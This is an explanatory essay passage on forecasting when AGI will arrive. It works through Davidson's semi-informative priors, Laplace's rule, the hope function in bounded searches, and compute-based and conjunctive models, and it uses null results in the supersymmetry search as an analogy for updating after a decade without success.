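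The choice of rule matters less when there is more evidence. Based on Chile's last three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, their method gives a 38% chance that no other will occur before 2030, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. Based on the fourteen since 1906, their method gives 44%, while Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 40%. But an AI milestone that nobody has reached has no successes to count, so the starting assumptions still matter.

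### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's 2021 report, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, replaces Laplace's hidden assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster has to choose:

- The regime start-time is the date from which failures begin to count.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.
- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, before anyone has seen a failure.
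- The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v, and n trials have failed, the chance of success on the next trial is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

E(p) is the average of p over the values the forecaster still considers possible. Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and v is 1. In general, the forecaster starts with v virtual successes among Nv virtual observations and adds each real failure to the number of observations. The share of successes is then v / (Nv + n), which is the same formula.

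The table gives Davidson's example of a forecaster who starts with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100.

| Virtual successes | Chance on the next trial after 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 300 |
| 1 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 150 |
| 10 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 110 |

He chose between these rows by asking which updates look reasonable. If a project has a 1% chance each year, fifty years of failure are unsurprising, so a fall to 1 in 600 is too large. It would make sense only if the forecaster knew from the start that the problem was either very easy or very hard. A hundred years of failure would have a probability of about 37%, which is surprising enough that a fall to 1 in 110 is too small. A fall that small would make sense for a forecaster who had seen many similar projects and knew how hard they were.

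Davidson preferred values from 0.5 to 1 virtual successes. One of his weaker arguments was that, with 1 virtual success or fewer, the starting distribution makes very low values of p at least as likely as slightly higher ones. He also found exactly 1 practical because it makes the first-trial probability easy to interpret, since a value of 1/N gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

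With an enormous number of virtual successes, even ten thousand years of failure would leave the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance almost unchanged. That would be right for a lottery with known odds, but nobody knows the odds for AGI.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

With one virtual success, the chance of success within the next t trials is

t / (N + n + t − 1)

For the sixteen years from 2020 to 2036, a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 gives an 8.9% chance, 1 in 300 gives 4.2%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input, and Davidson had only rough evidence for its value. He looked at four groups of comparable cases, called reference classes.

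He gave the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful advances, which took a median of 75 years. Because such a list leaves out failed projects, he also made a cautious estimate of a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. An optimistic estimate of a 50% chance in the first fifty years corresponds to about 1 in 50.

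Davidson used the history of technologies that transformed work and society to suggest an upper limit on AGI's first-trial probability. He assumed that there had been two such technologies and spread their probability over time in proportion to technological progress. AGI must be less likely in any year than a transformative technology of any kind, so its first-trial probability should be below about 1 in 130. He reached a similar limit, about 1 in 100, by supposing that scientists were working on ten such technologies in 2020, because a higher figure would imply that new ones arrive implausibly often.

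The remaining group, notable mathematical conjectures, had the best data but the weakest connection to AGI. The research organization AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.

Davidson put the first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's summary of his report, gives his best guess as 4%, which is the chance by 2036 that results from that central value. He called all four arguments weak and thought that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The forecast is almost as uncertain, because reducing a small first-trial probability to a third reduces the chance by 2036 to just over a third.

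### When to start counting, and what to count

1956 is a natural year to start counting years without AGI, but other dates are defensible. A later start is around 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy a computer roughly as powerful as a human brain. Earlier starts include around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols, and the first societies, since people have tried to save themselves work from then on. Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 for each date.

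| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

In the last column, a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as 2019 as an attempt at AGI. Davidson corrected this by weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, including them lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to between 4% and 5%, a much smaller fall than in the table.

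Counting researchers instead of years raises the forecast. Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He then set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would give the same answer as calendar years. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so each of its years counted as about 2.5 years at the average rate. The 64 past years become 159 failures, and the 16 future years become 40 new trials. With N at 300, the chance by 2036 is 40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, about twice the calendar-year figure. Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but here the added future trials have the larger effect.

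Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run as a trial. To find the first-trial probability, he needed to know how much progress an increase in computing power represents. One estimate came from image recognition, where efficiency rose 44-fold while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. This suggested that one doubling of research is equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. Other estimates came from biology. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, and the nervous systems of all our ancestors may have performed 10⁴¹ over the course of evolution. He considered giving AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run reached one of these totals.

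The evolutionary figure makes AGI look far harder, yet it gave a higher chance of AGI by 2036, about 17% compared with 12%. This is because Davidson combined it with the assumption that AGI was impossible below 10²¹ operations. Developers had passed that level only recently, so the start date was late and there were few failures to update on. His average for computing power, which included another model with an upper limit on the search, was 15%.

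His overall forecast gave a starting weight of 30% to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then lowered the weight of any version that had made AGI by 2020 likely. For example, suppose a forecaster is equally confident in first-trial probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The probability of 64 null years is 12%, 61% and 94% respectively, so the weights become 7%, 36% and 56%. His full calculation gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious inputs lowered the 2036 figure to 1%, and more aggressive ones raised it to 18%.

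### Why a late null decade moves the forecast so little

Suppose ten more years had passed without success before the forecaster looked sixteen years ahead. The table gives the chance of success in those sixteen years, assuming one virtual success and counting each calendar year as a trial.

| First-trial probability | Before any failures | After 64 failures | After 74 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
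| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 18% |
| 1 in 50 | 25% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 13.9% | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the additional decade lowers the chance from 8.9% to 8.5%. Ten failures raise N + n in the formula from 164 to 174, a 6% increase, and the forecast falls by a slightly smaller percentage.

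The decade has so little effect because the earlier failures had already largely ruled out high yearly chances. If the true yearly chance were 5%, the probability of 64 failures in a row would have been only 4%. At a yearly chance of 1% it is 53%, and at 0.1% it is 94%. The forecaster therefore enters the new decade believing that the yearly chance is probably low, which makes another null decade very likely. At a yearly chance of 1%, the probability of a null decade is 90%.

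In the bottom row, a forecaster who now gives AGI a 1.5% chance in the next sixteen years would already have said 1.6% in 1956, so their skepticism comes almost entirely from their starting assumptions, not from decades of failure. Davidson concluded that the failures up to 2020 could bring down very high forecasts but couldn't by themselves justify a forecast much below 5%.

These results depend on the null decade coming after many earlier years of failure. Someone might argue that serious attempts at AGI began only with GPT-3 in 2020, and that each year since then has been worth far more than a year in the 1970s. Starting with a first-trial probability of 1 in 20 and six failures by the end of 2026, they would give the next decade a 29% chance. If that decade passed without AGI, they would give the following one 22%. For someone who starts in 1956 with 1 in 100, the same null decade lowers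 the ten-year chance from 5.6% to 5.3%. Two people who agree on the formula can therefore disagree about whether a null decade matters, so the start date deserves more argument than it usually gets.

Counting trials by computing power instead of years makes less difference than one might expect. Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computing power. Under that conversion, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 per year becomes about 1 in 6,300 for each 1% increase in the largest training run. There were about 4,100 such increases from 1956 to 2020. If training runs have grown fivefold a year since then, there were about 970 more by the end of 2026, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would add 921 from 2027 to 2036. The chance of AGI in that decade would be 7.5%. If AGI did not arrive in that decade, the chance over the next 921 increases would be 7.0%.

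### The 8% forecast since 2021

Davidson's 8% forecast used evidence up to 2020, and he meant it as a starting point. He asked what someone should believe if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. He left out all evidence about what AI systems could do.

By his strict definition, AGI still had not arrived by late 2026. He had calculated in advance that a null result up to 2025 should lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that fall comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen, since 11/16 of 8% is 5.5%.

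Computing power has probably grown faster than he expected. His central case had spending on the largest training run rising to $1 billion by 2036 while computing became a hundred times cheaper, or about 1,000 increases of 1% over sixteen years. At fivefold growth a year, developers made nearly that many in six years. That count is uncertain, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and a largest run of that size would imply only about 580 increases since GPT-3. On either count, the conversion of 1 in 6,300 gave AGI less than a 10% chance, so its absence is close to what that version of the model predicted. The version that gave an even chance by 10²⁴ operations has done worse, because developers have passed that level without reaching AGI.

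The larger problem is that the framework ignores progress. It counts 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, which lower the estimate, even though AI improved enormously in those years. Models rose on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and began to lead part of the research themselves. Davidson wrote that his framework is less useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. Those measurements are still disputed, but they are now far more informative than the fact that AGI has not arrived, so neither 8% nor 4.6% is suitable as a current forecast.

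Forecasters can still use the formula more narrowly, to work out how much the absence of success should count by itself, before they add what they know about progress.

### Objections and replies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised several objections in the comments on Davidson's forum post about the work, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). He doubted that Laplace's 50% for the first year was so absurd, because the Dartmouth organizers had been "gloriously optimistic" in proposing that ten people could make a significant advance in two months. Davidson agreed that this was some reason for a higher first-trial probability. But he thought the organizers would have been wrong to be that confident, even if they were sincere, since the fast technological successes he had listed took more than fifty years on average. The organizers had also promised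 only an advance on one or more problems, which is much less than AGI.

Sempere also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. Davidson had lowered the first-trial probability because AGI is a highly ambitious goal, then lowered the forecast again for the years of failure. But people may know the goal is ambitious only because 65 years of work had not reached it. Davidson answered that a machine able to automate nearly all labor would have looked ambitious in 1956 too. He conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, in which case the range was too low.

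This objection is the most useful one for anyone planning to learn from a future decade of null results. A person who chooses a first-trial probability for 1956 today already knows what happened next. A forecaster can avoid this problem by writing down the probability for a new milestone before work on it begins.

Sempere and Davidson also disagreed about whether the refinements matter. Sempere calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2028, Laplace's rule would give about a 10% chance by 2036, close to Davidson's 8%, and that counting days instead of years would barely change this. Davidson pointed out that his 8% assumed only that AGI had not arrived by 2020. If it had still not arrived by 2028, his figure would be about 4%. He accepted that the length of a trial eventually stops mattering, but only after so much time that, under Laplace's rule, AGI would almost certainly have arrived already.

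Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the academics who reviewed the report, also discussed its assumption that attempts are independent and have a constant chance of success. That is plainly false for a technology that developers build in stages. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson mainly replied that models with several steps gave yearly chances within a factor of two of his after a few decades, provided that they agreed with his on the chance over the first century. He argued that his results depended on the inputs rather than the exact shape of the model. This is a good answer to the objection that the chance was lower in the early years, but it doesn't cover a chance that rises suddenly late in the search.

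Another reviewer disliked using a single probability, because it treats a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias alike. Davidson replied that he wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and agreed that a more cautious approach to decisions might recommend preparing for AGI even when preparing had lower expected benefits. For null results, the number of virtual successes already captures part of the difference between the coins. We would give both a 50% chance of heads on the first toss, but after ten tails we should change only our estimate for the coin of unknown bias.

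A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework useless because there is no clear "first trial" and no reason its chance of success should be related to that of later trials. Nobody can point to the first attempt at AGI, but a forecaster can state the same assumption as a chance over a longer period. A chance of 1 in 300 for the first year is equivalent to 25% for the first century, a figure people can argue about sensibly. The objection about later trials is harder to answer, because it amounts to saying that the rate can change.

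### Open mathematical problems and a changing rate

The model can be far off if the rate isn't fixed, as open problems in mathematics show. If each of 100 problems has a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, which is AI Impacts' rate, we should expect about 0.3 solutions in six months, and solving 32 of them should take about 65 years.

If AI systems improved until they could solve 32 of those 100 problems in six months, that would be more than a hundred times the old rate.

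The comparison would be fair only if the 100 problems resembled the ones behind the old rate. AI Impacts collected notable conjectures without selecting them for difficulty. The most famous open problems might be harder than those or attract more effort, so 1 in 170 could be the wrong rate for them. It would be better to compare the new rate with the earlier record of the same problems.

A forecaster who relied on the record of failure would not expect such a burst. For a problem that had been open for sixty years, the rule t / (T + t) gives a 0.8% chance of being solved in the next six months. That would be a fair summary of how well human mathematicians had done, but it would be wrong as a forecast because something other than them had begun to solve the problems.

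Measuring effort instead of time would explain only a little of the higher rate. If computing power grows fivefold a year, six months include about 81 increases of 1%, compared with 32 in an average six months between 1956 and 2020. That would explain a rate 2.5 times higher, far less than 100 times. A more likely explanation would be that many of the problems had been too hard for AI systems below a certain level of ability, and that a large number became solvable at about the same time once systems reached it.

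The same could happen with an AI milestone after a null decade. If 2036 ends without AGI, the fixed-rate model will give a reasonable estimate of how far to lower the chance of success at the old rate. The forecaster should separately estimate the probability of a change in the rate, because eighty years of failure with earlier methods would be weak evidence about a new method.

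## Sizing the update when the search has an end

If the yearly chance of success is fixed but unknown, each failure lowers the estimate for the next attempt. But in a search through a limited number of places, each empty place lowers the chance that the search will ever succeed while raising the chance that the next place holds the target. A forecaster who treats an AI milestone as this kind of search could end a null decade with a higher forecast for the next decade than they had for the one that just ended.

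### A letter in a desk

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else otherwise. The desk has eight drawers, and the assistant is equally likely to use any of them, so each drawer starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter.

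Let L be the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number that have turned out to be empty. If the letter is in the desk, the chance of finding nothing in i drawers is (n − i)/n. If it is somewhere else, finding nothing is certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is in the desk is L(n − i)/n divided by L(n − i)/n + (1 − L). Multiplying the top and bottom by n gives

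chance that the letter is in the desk = L(n − i) / (n − iL)

The n − i unopened drawers are equally likely, so dividing by n − i gives

chance that it is in the next drawer = L / (n − iL)

Each failure subtracts L from both the numerator and denominator of the first fraction, which makes the fraction smaller unless L is 1. In the second fraction, only the denominator shrinks, so the chance rises.

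| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

A student in Jerusalem found a shortcut, which is to treat the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere as two extra drawers that nobody can open. Together with the desk's eight drawers, that makes ten equally likely places. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places are left, and four of them are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk is therefore 4/6, and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/6.

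The chance rises as drawers turn up empty, but the later drawers were no better bets at the start. In a Graham Greene novel, a rich man invites six guests to pull Christmas crackers, one of which may contain a bomb, and one guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. If there is a 50% chance of a bomb, each guest faces a 1 in 12 risk before the game begins. The last guest's risk rises to 1 in 7 if the first five crackers are safe, but the chance of that is only 7 in 12, so the last guest's overall risk is still 1 in 12.

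The same arithmetic applies to waiting. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving in the thirty years from 2027 to 2056, spread evenly, or about 27% per decade. If the first decade passes without it, the chance of arrival by the end of 2056 falls to 73%, but the chance for the next decade rises to 36%. If the second decade is also null, both figures are 57%. The conditioning formula gives the same results for a forecast curve that rises linearly to 80%.

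### How people judge a fruitless search

Falk and colleagues tested 61 students, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last years of high school. One story was about the desk, and the other was about a tourist at a bus stop late at night, with a 60% chance that the bus was still running and six five-minute intervals in which it could come. Some versions were about the whole search and others about the next step. In some, students gave numbers, and in others they said only whether the chance had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each student answered two problems that differed in story, scope and answer format.

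No student gave a fully correct set of numbers, but students did better on the direction of each change. Thirty-five correctly lowered the chance for the whole search, and 27 correctly raised the chance for the next step. Only 12 did both. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 15 would have done both by luck, so there is little sign that students saw how the two chances are related.

Two mistakes accounted for about two thirds of the answers. Some students kept the chance for the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points from the total for each empty drawer. This gave them 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven empty drawers, but the right answers are 78%, 67% and 33%. Falk and colleagues think that the students treated probability as a property of the desk, like its color, rather than as a measure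 of what they knew about the letter.

Forecasters can make the same mistakes. In the thirty-year example, someone who still gives 80% by 2056 after a null decade hasn't updated. Someone who subtracts the decade's 27 points gets 53%, which is twenty points too low because they haven't redistributed the lost probability among the remaining possibilities.

In follow-up surveys, the researchers drew the missing 20% as two locked drawers in a ten-drawer desk. With this picture, a third of 54 students got the desk problem right. In a second group of 109, 44% were right about the whole desk and 67% about the next drawer. All 163 students were then given the bus problem, which has the same structure, and none solved it. Professional forecasters might do better than students answering on paper. But if people can solve a problem with a picture in front of them and fail at one with the same structure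 a page later, forecasters should calculate the update rather than trust their intuition about how hopeful to be.

### A range of training compute

Davidson's report includes a model that works like the desk, with orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in training compute as the drawers. He assumed that AGI needs at least 10²¹ operations and probably no more than 10⁴¹, a range of twenty orders of magnitude. He gave a 20% probability to AGI needing more than that and divided the other 80% evenly across the range, so each order of magnitude has a 4% chance of being the one in which AGI arrives.

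This is a log-uniform distribution, in which every tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough. It reflects the same uncertainty that led Davidson to count computing power in steps of 1%. If Davidson had instead spread the probability evenly over the number of operations, 90% of it would have been in the last tenfold increase.

After k orders of magnitude without AGI, the chance for the next one is

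4% / (1 − 0.04k)

It is a desk with twenty drawers that open and five that don't.

| Largest training run so far, without AGI | Chance that the next tenfold increase is enough | Chance that 10⁴¹ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 4% | 80% |
| 10²⁶ | 5% | 75% |
| 10³¹ | 7% | 67% |
| 10³⁶ | 10% | 50% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 17% | 17% |

Davidson started from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ operations, and kept his assumption about falling computing prices. His model's probability of AGI by that year was then 15% if the largest training run cost $100 million, and 29% if it cost $100 billion.

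AGI by his definition still doesn't exist, so a forecaster can redo the calculation for 2026. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) says that most of Anthropic's models from that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. If the largest run used 10²⁶ operations, five of the twenty orders of magnitude have passed without AGI, and the chance of AGI in the next one is 5.0%. If it used 10²⁷, the chance is 5.3%. If runs have grown fivefold a year since GPT-3, the largest is now about 5 × 10²⁷, and the chance is 5.5%. Because the scale is so long, a fiftyfold uncertainty about the largest run changes the chance by only about half a percentage point.

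Suppose the largest run starts at 10²⁶ operations and grows 2.5-fold a year from 2027 to 2036, or about four orders of magnitude in all. The model gives AGI a 20% chance in that decade. If it doesn't arrive, the chance that 10⁴¹ operations would be enough falls from 75% to 69%, but the chance of AGI in the following decade, with the same growth, rises to 25%. With a fixed but unknown rate, by contrast, a null decade lowered the corresponding forecast from 7.5% to 7.0%.

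### Where the biological estimates came from

Both ends of Davidson's range come from biology. For the lower end, he reasoned that the first AGI would probably need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that developers would have to run it for at least two weeks to find its faults. His colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that matching the brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Two weeks is about a million seconds, so the lower end is 10²¹ operations. The upper end is Ajeya Cotra's evolutionary total, mentioned earlier.

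Cotra used several such figures, or anchors, in a 2020 report that put AGI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, argues that much of the report held up. Progress came from larger training runs, companies spent roughly what she expected, and the middle anchor alone gives nearly the same date as the weighted average of them all. But that date now looks about twenty years too late.

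According to the retrospective, the error came mainly from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%, or threefold. She had relied largely on the same image-recognition study as Davidson, and researchers had already found most of the big savings on that easy task. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, her inputs implied that usable computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the corrected figures into a later model by Davidson, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

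Astral Codex Ten also finds that the anchors match how far AI still seems to be from AGI. This is only an impression, since nobody can check an estimate of what AGI needs until someone builds it. Eliezer Yudkowsky never trusted the anchors, and he expected someone to find a new approach before the computing power in Cotra's forecast became available. No such approach has replaced large-scale training, but his conclusion that AGI would come sooner than 2050 has held up better than her date. The biological figures still help mark out a very wide range, but they are poor evidence for any particular point in it.

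The mistake about algorithms affects the log-uniform model too, because Davidson's version counts raw operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since GPT-3, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is equivalent to one of about 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 2020. The table compares raw operations with operations adjusted for efficiency, assuming for the adjusted figures that the tripling continues to 2036.

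| | Raw operations | Adjusted for better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude covered by the end of 2026 | 5 | 7.9 |
| Orders of magnitude covered from 2027 to 2036 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 | 20% | 51% |
| Chance that 10⁴¹ is enough, before the decade | 75% | 71% |
| The same chance after a null decade | 69% | 40% |

With the efficiency adjustment, a decade of null results would be strong evidence that AGI needs more compute than the whole range covers. It would also leave only about three and a half orders of magnitude to search, which developers would cover in four years. Nobody knows whether efficiency can triple every year for another decade, so the second column is best read as a warning that a forecaster who counts only raw operations while algorithms improve will underestimate how much of the range has been searched.

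### When several steps have to come first

A letter hidden in a desk may turn up in the first drawer searched, but a technology that needs several breakthroughs can't arrive until the last of them. Davidson's conjunctive model captures this. He compares it to forecasting that, by 2036, people will find a unified theory of physics, land on Mars and put up a building more than a kilometer tall. If the parts are independent, the chance of having all of them by some date is the product of the chances of having each by then.

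Suppose AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the first hundred years of research. If it is a single achievement, the basic formula from the previous section, with one virtual success, spreads that chance so that the first year is the most likely one. If it needs two independent parts, each must have a 50% chance in the first century. The chance that a given part is finished after t years is then t / (t + 100), and the chance that both are finished is

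(t / (t + 100))²

After ten years this is only 0.8%, compared with 3.2% for a single achievement. The annual chance starts at about 1 in 10,000, overtakes the single-achievement figure after about 30 years, peaks after about 70 and then slowly declines.

| Independent parts | Chance in the first ten years | Chance in the next sixteen years, after 64 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
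| 2 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 6.9% |

If many parts are missing, an early decade of null results is therefore almost no evidence, since nobody should have expected success that soon. Davidson got similar results from a sequential model, in which developers have to finish the steps in order and can complete at most one a year, so early success is even less likely. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success stays below the simple model's for about fifty years.

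Both models hold the chance of success in the first century fixed, so lowering the probability in the early years raises it in the later ones. Someone who explains a null first decade by saying that "several things had to come first" therefore has to accept a larger update from a null seventh decade. People sometimes use that explanation to excuse any number of failures, which neither model supports.

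Like the rest of Davidson's framework, both models leave out the most useful evidence, which is progress so far, including how many parts are already finished. In the two-part example, after 64 years, the chance of AGI in the next sixteen years is 8.9% if one part is done and 0.8% if neither is. The 5.4% in the table is roughly the average of the two for someone who doesn't know which is true. A forecaster who believes that a milestone has several parts should list them and forecast each one separately. If four of five parts are finished in a decade that ends without AGI, the forecast should probably go up.

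The assumption that the parts are independent is also doubtful for AI. One general method, training large models on more data, has improved language, mathematics and programming together. If one breakthrough tends to bring the others, the milestone is more like a single achievement than a list of separate ones.

### Supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists have carried out a search of this kind and calculated how much evidence its null results provided. The theory of supersymmetry predicts that every known particle has a heavier partner, but nobody has yet seen one. Many physicists expected the partners to be light enough for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva to produce, because if they were very heavy, large numbers would have to cancel almost exactly to give the Z boson, a known particle, its measured mass. Each search that found nothing ruled out another range of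 low masses.

In *Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?*, Balázs, Buckley and colleagues (2012) tested a constrained version of supersymmetry, which has only a few adjustable numbers, against the Standard Model (the established theory of particles) with a simple form of dark matter added. They capped the constrained theory's two main mass settings at 2 TeV (the TeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass) and calculated the likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence in turn.

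| Evidence, in the order they added it | Factor by which it lowered the odds on constrained supersymmetry | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Failed searches for the Higgs boson at LEP, an earlier collider, and for dark matter | 15 | 15 |
| Failed search for partner particles at the LHC | 2 | 30 |
| First signs of the Higgs boson at the LHC, early 2012 | 6 | 185 |

Spreading the initial probability over the masses differently gave a total of 197. In the paper's example, a physicist who started at 50 to 1 in favor of the theory should end up at 1 to 4 after applying a ratio of roughly 1 to 200.

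The search for the partners only halved the odds. Most of the drop came from the Higgs boson, because few of the theory's remaining versions could make it as heavy as the evidence required. The dark matter experiment barely changed the odds, because it mostly excluded versions that LEP had already excluded. If Balázs and colleagues had added it first, its effect would have seemed larger, but the final odds would have been the same.

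The total also depended heavily on an older, disputed measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The measurement favored light partners, so it had concentrated the theory's probability in the region that LEP then searched. This made the failure to find partners there count more against the theory. When Balázs and colleagues left out the measurement but kept the search results the same, the total fell from almost 200 to between 8 and 26, depending on the starting distribution, and they thought even those figures were too high.

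These figures apply only to the low-mass version of the theory, with superpartners up to 2 TeV. Suppose a physicist gives a 50% probability to that version, 25% to a version with heavier superpartners that every search would have missed, and 25% to there being no superpartners. A ratio of 1 to 185 against the low-mass version almost eliminates it. But the physicist's total credence in supersymmetry falls only from 75% to about 50%, because the null results are as likely if superpartners are heavier as they are if there are none.

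Fowlie (2014), in *CMSSM, naturalness and the "fine-tuning price" of the Very Large Hadron Collider*, removed the limit and let the masses run up to the Planck scale. The LHC results still lowered the CMSSM's odds against one form of the Standard Model by a factor of about 500. A future collider about seven times as powerful would lower them by a further factor of 400 if it found nothing. Colliders can search only a small part of the mass range, but the measured mass of the Z boson had already put most of the theory's probability near the bottom of it. Finding nothing can therefore change the odds a lot even when the search has no hard end, provided the theory makes the first places searched much more likely than the rest.

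The choice of rival mattered even more. Fowlie also compared the theory with a form of the Standard Model in which enormous effects from the Planck scale must cancel almost perfectly. After the LHC results, constrained supersymmetry was still favored over that rival by a factor of about 10³⁰. *Bayesian analysis and naturalness of (Next-to-)Minimal Supersymmetric Models* (2017) compared constrained supersymmetry with a more flexible supersymmetric theory. The mass of the Z boson alone favored the flexible theory by a factor of between 3 and 20. With the mass of the Higgs boson included, the result ranged from a factor of 3 for the constrained theory to a factor of 6 for the flexible one. AI forecasters face the same choice, since comparing a hypothesis with "AGI by a different method" will give a different answer from comparing it with "no AGI this century."

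### Does the search have an end?

Someone searching a desk can count the drawers before opening one. An AI forecaster also needs a reason, other than hope of success, to believe the search has an end. The evolutionary estimate partly provides one. Evolution did produce human intelligence, so a process with roughly that much computation has worked at least once. But the estimate covers only computation inside nervous systems and leaves out the environment where the animals lived and competed. Evolution may also have been lucky, and the selection effect described earlier would hide that. The figure itself is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten gives it as 10⁴⁵, which would mean twenty-four orders of magnitude instead of twenty, and a 4% rather than 5% chance for the next one after 10²⁶.

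Each failure must also permanently rule out a place to look. An empty drawer stays empty, but a training run that fails today might succeed in 2035 with the same number of operations and better algorithms. Counting in adjusted operations partly solves this problem, but it doesn't account for an entirely new method, which would be more like a second desk to search.

A forecaster who wrongly assumes that the search has an end will make the worst errors late in it. In a Sherlock Holmes story, the detective is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. He stays certain as five turn out to be empty, so he is sure the pearl is in the last one. He finds it there, but if he hadn't, his theory would have left him no other possibility. The log-uniform model would behave the same way without the 20% that Davidson kept for the region beyond 10⁴¹. The share kept back largely determines the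 forecast by the end of the search, even if it seemed like a detail at the start. After nineteen failures, the chance of success in the last order of magnitude would be 100% with nothing kept back, 49% with 5% kept back, 17% with 20%, and 5% with 50%.

A forecaster who gives a milestone an 80% chance within thirty years, and gives it the same chance within thirty years after a null decade, has moved the end of the search from 2056 to 2066 without updating on the null result. A new estimate of what the milestone requires could justify the move, but the null decade doesn't. Davidson says his main framework, in which the chance of success falls as failures accumulate, is unsuitable for anyone confident that AGI will arrive by some definite point. He recommends that they use a uniform or normal distribution instead.

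Most forecasters won't be sure which kind of problem they have, but they can divide their credence between the two. Suppose someone splits theirs equally between the log-uniform model, counted in raw operations, and the model with a fixed but unknown rate. Their forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2036 is the average of 20% and 7.5%, or about 14%. If that decade passes without AGI, the log-uniform model's share falls to 46%, because the fixed-rate model gave a null result a somewhat higher probability. For the following decade, the log-uniform model's forecast rises to 25% and the fixed-rate model's falls to 7%, so the weighted average is about 15%. The forecaster is now less confident that 10⁴¹ operations would be enough, but their forecast for the next ten years has hardly changed.

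## Weighing rival explanations of the failure

After a decade of null results, forecasters may not know why they have not seen the milestone. The task may be harder than they thought. It may be impossible with the present method, or with any method. A government or a war may have stopped the work, or someone may have succeeded without anyone noticing. Each explanation implies a different forecast for the next decade, so forecasters should update the probabilities of all of them together.

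### Updating the whole list

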